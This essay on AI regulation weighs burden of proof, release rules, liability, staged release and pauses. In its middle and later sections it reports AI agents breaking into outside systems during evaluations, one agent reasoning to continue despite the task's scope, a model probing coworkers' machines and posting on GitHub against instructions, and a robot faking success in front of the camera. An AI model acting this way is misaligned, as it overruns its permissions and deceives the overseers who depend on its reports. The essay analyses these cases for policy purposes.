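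The arithmetic gives this view some support. If releasing a system would save a million lives but might kill all 8 billion people, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 8,000. A model that started with a 20% chance of disaster would have to pass seven independent tests like the one above to get below that threshold. However, Yampolskiy bases his conclusion only on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a solution to this case would also cover the easier ones. Even if so, failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that the easier ones are unsolvable. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

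In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls extinction a real possibility and says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. The bills in Congress that would ban superintelligence are narrower. MIRI's condition for restarting development would also need verification, because someone would have to judge whether the alignment problem had been solved.

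The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate forum that AI developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to a regulator that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose there is a 7% chance that a model has the ability. If the developer must show that the ability is absent, the model can't be released, but if a regulator must show that it is present, the release can go ahead. The standard of proof matters just as much. Requiring certainty would amount to banning advanced AI, because nobody could meet that standard. If the standard were at most a 1% chance, the model in the example would need three clean, independent tests.

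Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague to serve as a legal requirement. As a minimum, he would require proof that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. If any system crossed one of these red lines, a regulator would remove it from the market. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down, though someone with the weights could presumably run them without that code. In a 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, he still wanted companies to prove that their AI is safe, and thought "safe" much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

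### How good is the comparison with drugs and reactors?

*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which backed a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, made a more modest version of the comparison. It noted that companies that make food, medicines and buildings often have to test their products before release, and said AI should be no different. But a duty to test doesn't determine what a company should do when the tests are inconclusive.

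Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects if trials show that the benefits are greater, which is close to the calculation above. The comparison fits the pathogen case badly, though, because people in a drug trial aren't trying to use the drug to hurt others.

Nuclear power is a better comparison for severity, since a bad accident harms people who never agreed to the risk. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". But engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do. OpenAI says it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. That explains why the safety cases are weaker but doesn't excuse it, since no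 regulator would license a reactor because its designers found it too complicated to analyse.

### Harm before release

Rules that apply at release assume that a product does most of its harm afterwards. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (AI Impacts) that this assumption fails for advanced AI. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, but an AI system still in development might copy itself over the internet, manipulate the staff who test it or exploit weaknesses in its hardware. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such harm.

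Korzekwa also doubts that a test of the finished product would be reliable. In one early experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. He doesn't propose an alternative, and he thinks product-safety rules could still be useful as part of a wider system.

Later events have supported his argument, which looked speculative in 2023. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before their release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* adds that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations. These incidents were not catastrophes, but a rule about release would not have prevented any of them.

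The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that if a company finds a dangerous ability and decides not to release the model, it still has the model, which could be stolen or released by mistake. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require guarantees before development starts. Those rules would apply before a dangerous model exists, but regulators would have no model to test. They would have to rely on the planned training data, the amount of compute and the abilities of earlier models.

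OpenAI has partly accepted the point in its rules for developing "Critical" models. In the pathogen case, a rule about release is still worth having, because most potential poisoners can't access a model until a company releases it.

### Assuming the ability is there

When Anthropic's tests left a model in the "zone of ambiguity", the company added the stricter safeguards without waiting for a definite result. It reports that this was feasible and that the cost was reasonable.

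OpenAI has adopted a similar policy for computer security. By December 2025 it was planning as though every new model might pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set stronger safeguards for its release instead of withholding it.

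The main attraction of this approach is that safeguards are easier to test than the absence of an ability. A red team can attack a filter and see whether anything gets through. If the team fails after a serious effort, that is direct evidence about the protection the public will have, though it can't rule out a cleverer attack.

Taken literally, the assumption calls for much stronger safeguards. In the example, safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm make release worthwhile up to a possible harm of about 1,300, but only because the ability is probably absent. A developer who treated the ability as certain could accept a possible harm of no more than 90 with the same safeguards. If the possible harm were 1,000, the safeguards would have to prevent more than 99% of it.

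Both companies also favour releasing models in stages, and OpenAI gives its long-running research model as an example of why. After withdrawing the model from staff, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored its user's computers and tried to reach other employees' machines, both without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the following weeks.

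Critics worry that developers can relax their own precautions. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026) says that Anthropic's new policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

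### Putting the rules where the harm happens

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that it is a mistake to regulate models at all. He says a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and can't cause harm until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. He adds that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for a bad purpose.

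Howard thinks the only way to prevent misuse would be to deny the public direct access to the model and offer only a narrow, filtered service. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage, and others would try to get the weights by theft or bribery. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, hold users liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use desktop DNA printers to make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considers a big job but much smaller than controlling the world's computers.

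*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues for looking beyond the model because the model can lack the information needed to recognize misuse. A phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to click a link before a deadline. The web page behind the link makes the email malicious, but the model never sees that page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites work better because they have information about the linked page.

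Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same argument to pathogens. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also argue that the written information is easy to find, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. The 2026 laboratory trial, in which novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it, fits this view. But Anthropic now accepts that its strongest models could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so the difficulty of the practical work may offer less protection than it did in 2024.

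Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against refusals, because a model has to guess the user's intentions before it can refuse. A capability limit doesn't require that guess. A model that never learned virology can't help anyone misuse it, whatever they claim to be doing, but it can't help a vaccine researcher either. Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agrees that some safety measures belong in the surrounding system but argues that others make sense in the model.

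Großmann's version, from November 2026, is about alignment, which he thinks nobody can establish once and for all by checking a model. One of his examples also applies to capability limits. Suppose an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, and a new pathogen later appears that relies on nearly the same interaction. The AI's ability would then be dangerous, although the model itself hadn't changed. A certificate issued before the pathogen appeared would be out of date even if the test had been perfect.

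Großmann therefore wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, stronger institutions and clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent. He partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects still pass through people and institutions. But he replies that institutions also adapt to AI, which can create new risks. For example, AI could make comments and applications so easy to submit that they overwhelm public bodies built to handle what people can write without AI.

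### When the harm is too large to pay for

Rules about use often rely on liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), an essay reposted on nuclear-news, Matt Stoller sets out the view that AI products may be extremely risky but are manageable if courts apply ordinary rules, such as negligence and fraud law, to the people who build them.

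This works as long as the developer can afford the damages. Suppose a developer keeps all the benefit of a release and has assets worth 100 units. If the harm is 10,000 units, safeguards would reduce it to 1,000, which is still more than the developer can pay, so it stands to lose 100 with or without them. Release is therefore worth 2 units on average to the developer with safeguards and 3 without, so liability would encourage it to release the model without them. Society as a whole would lose 61 units on average with safeguards and 690 without.

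An article in the magazine Noema proposes that courts make developers pay for creating the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, since nobody can collect damages for the catastrophe itself. Developers would pay when a system causes a smaller harm of a similar kind. For example, a developer whose agents broke into one company would pay for that break-in and for the chance of a much bigger one. A court would have to estimate that chance, which is no easier than estimating whether a model has a dangerous ability.

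Whether a developer can reverse the harm also matters. When OpenAI's research model posted its results on GitHub against instructions, the company quickly took the post down. But OpenAI notes that other people had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries in the same programming contest cited it. The leak did no damage because it only revealed a faster way to train a small language model. Taking down a post that contained a method for making a pathogen would have been just as ineffective.

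### Does harm need a malicious user?

Howard's claim that a model can't do harm without being used is true in the sense that someone has to run it, but the 2026 incidents show that this person need not intend any harm. OpenAI had given its agents an evaluation, and nobody had told them to attack outside systems. Großmann reports that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

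A law against misuse would not have stopped these agents, because the user had not misused them. A law that held companies responsible for what their agents do might have made OpenAI more careful, and Großmann wants this kind of responsibility. Rules about use can therefore cover agents that act without instructions, but only if "use" includes running a model inside the company that made it. Howard's distinction between developing a model and using it then becomes much less clear, because developers run their models constantly during training and testing.

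For now, a pathogen attack requires someone to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, so defences outside the model have a better chance of stopping it than of stopping an attack carried out entirely by software. Russell warned in 2023 that AI systems could already buy DNA synthesis and hire people online, so an agent might eventually arrange the physical steps without a malicious user.

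### Would a staged release give warning?

Staged release is useful if small failures come before large ones and developers notice them in time. OpenAI's experience suggests staged release can work for agents that misbehave by themselves. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a limited release covering 100,000 tasks should reveal about 100 examples.

Deliberate misuse is much less likely to show up. If one use in a million is a serious attempt to make a weapon, the same limited release has only a 10% chance of including one. The first users are also likely to be employees and trusted customers, who are less likely to try. A first stage without incidents is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't often misbehave by itself, but almost no evidence about what someone trying to cause harm could do with it.

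Developers could look for warnings more actively. Narayanan and Kapoor think red teams should try to find out what the newest models let attackers do, so that others can prepare their defences. They want the teams to stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor would give red teaming to outsiders, since a developer that found its model was good at hacking would have to admit it or keep quiet. They also expect monitoring to catch misuse more easily than refusals do, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account together.

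A warning helps only if people act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Russell is less confident that small incidents will be enough to make people act. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* (2026), he says the head of one AI company privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

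### What delay costs and what it buys

Delay also leads to preventable deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying the whole field by a year could lead to millions of deaths. Delaying one model by a year would lead to far fewer if doctors could use a slightly weaker one in the meantime, so the case against stopping the whole field is much stronger than the case against holding back a single release.

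Safeguards also add expense and delay. eWeek reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring would add 20% to the computing needed during development, and expects customers to wait longer for new agents. The extra computing is a substantial expense, but a small one compared with the possible losses from an epidemic.

The value of a delay depends on what researchers do with it. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he expects that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Howard, by contrast, advised governments to wait before regulating, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. His assumption that there is plenty of time is now much harder to defend,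 because AI has progressed so quickly since then.

Lifland (2026) thinks a pause of a year or two is far too short, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group expects that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the safety researchers. If that is correct, a two-year pause would have most of the drawbacks of delay without achieving its main purpose.

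### Would rivals stop too?

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

If a competitor is about to offer an equally capable and equally dangerous model, a company prevents little harm by withholding its own, but it also adds little benefit by releasing it, since customers can use the competitor's. The argument for releasing anyway works only if the cautious company would make a difference in some other way, for example by having better safeguards or by doing safety research that needs a leading model. Anthropic believes it does both.

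The argument also looks different to a government. If five developers each release a model with a 7% chance of having the dangerous ability, and the chances are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one model has it. Each company may consider its own risk acceptable while the public faces a much larger one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

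Russell told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives admit the risk is enormous and say privately that they wish they could stop. If he is right, many of these companies may prefer a general halt over continuing to race, and a law that bound all of them might get more support from the industry than its public statements suggest, though it would not bind companies in China.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The American lead is much shorter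 than the many years Lifland's group thinks are needed, so a pause by the United States alone would have to lead to an agreement fairly quickly.

Such an agreement would also need to be verified. If that takes the five years of work that Harack and colleagues expect, a pause starting in 2027 would at first depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews by inspectors.
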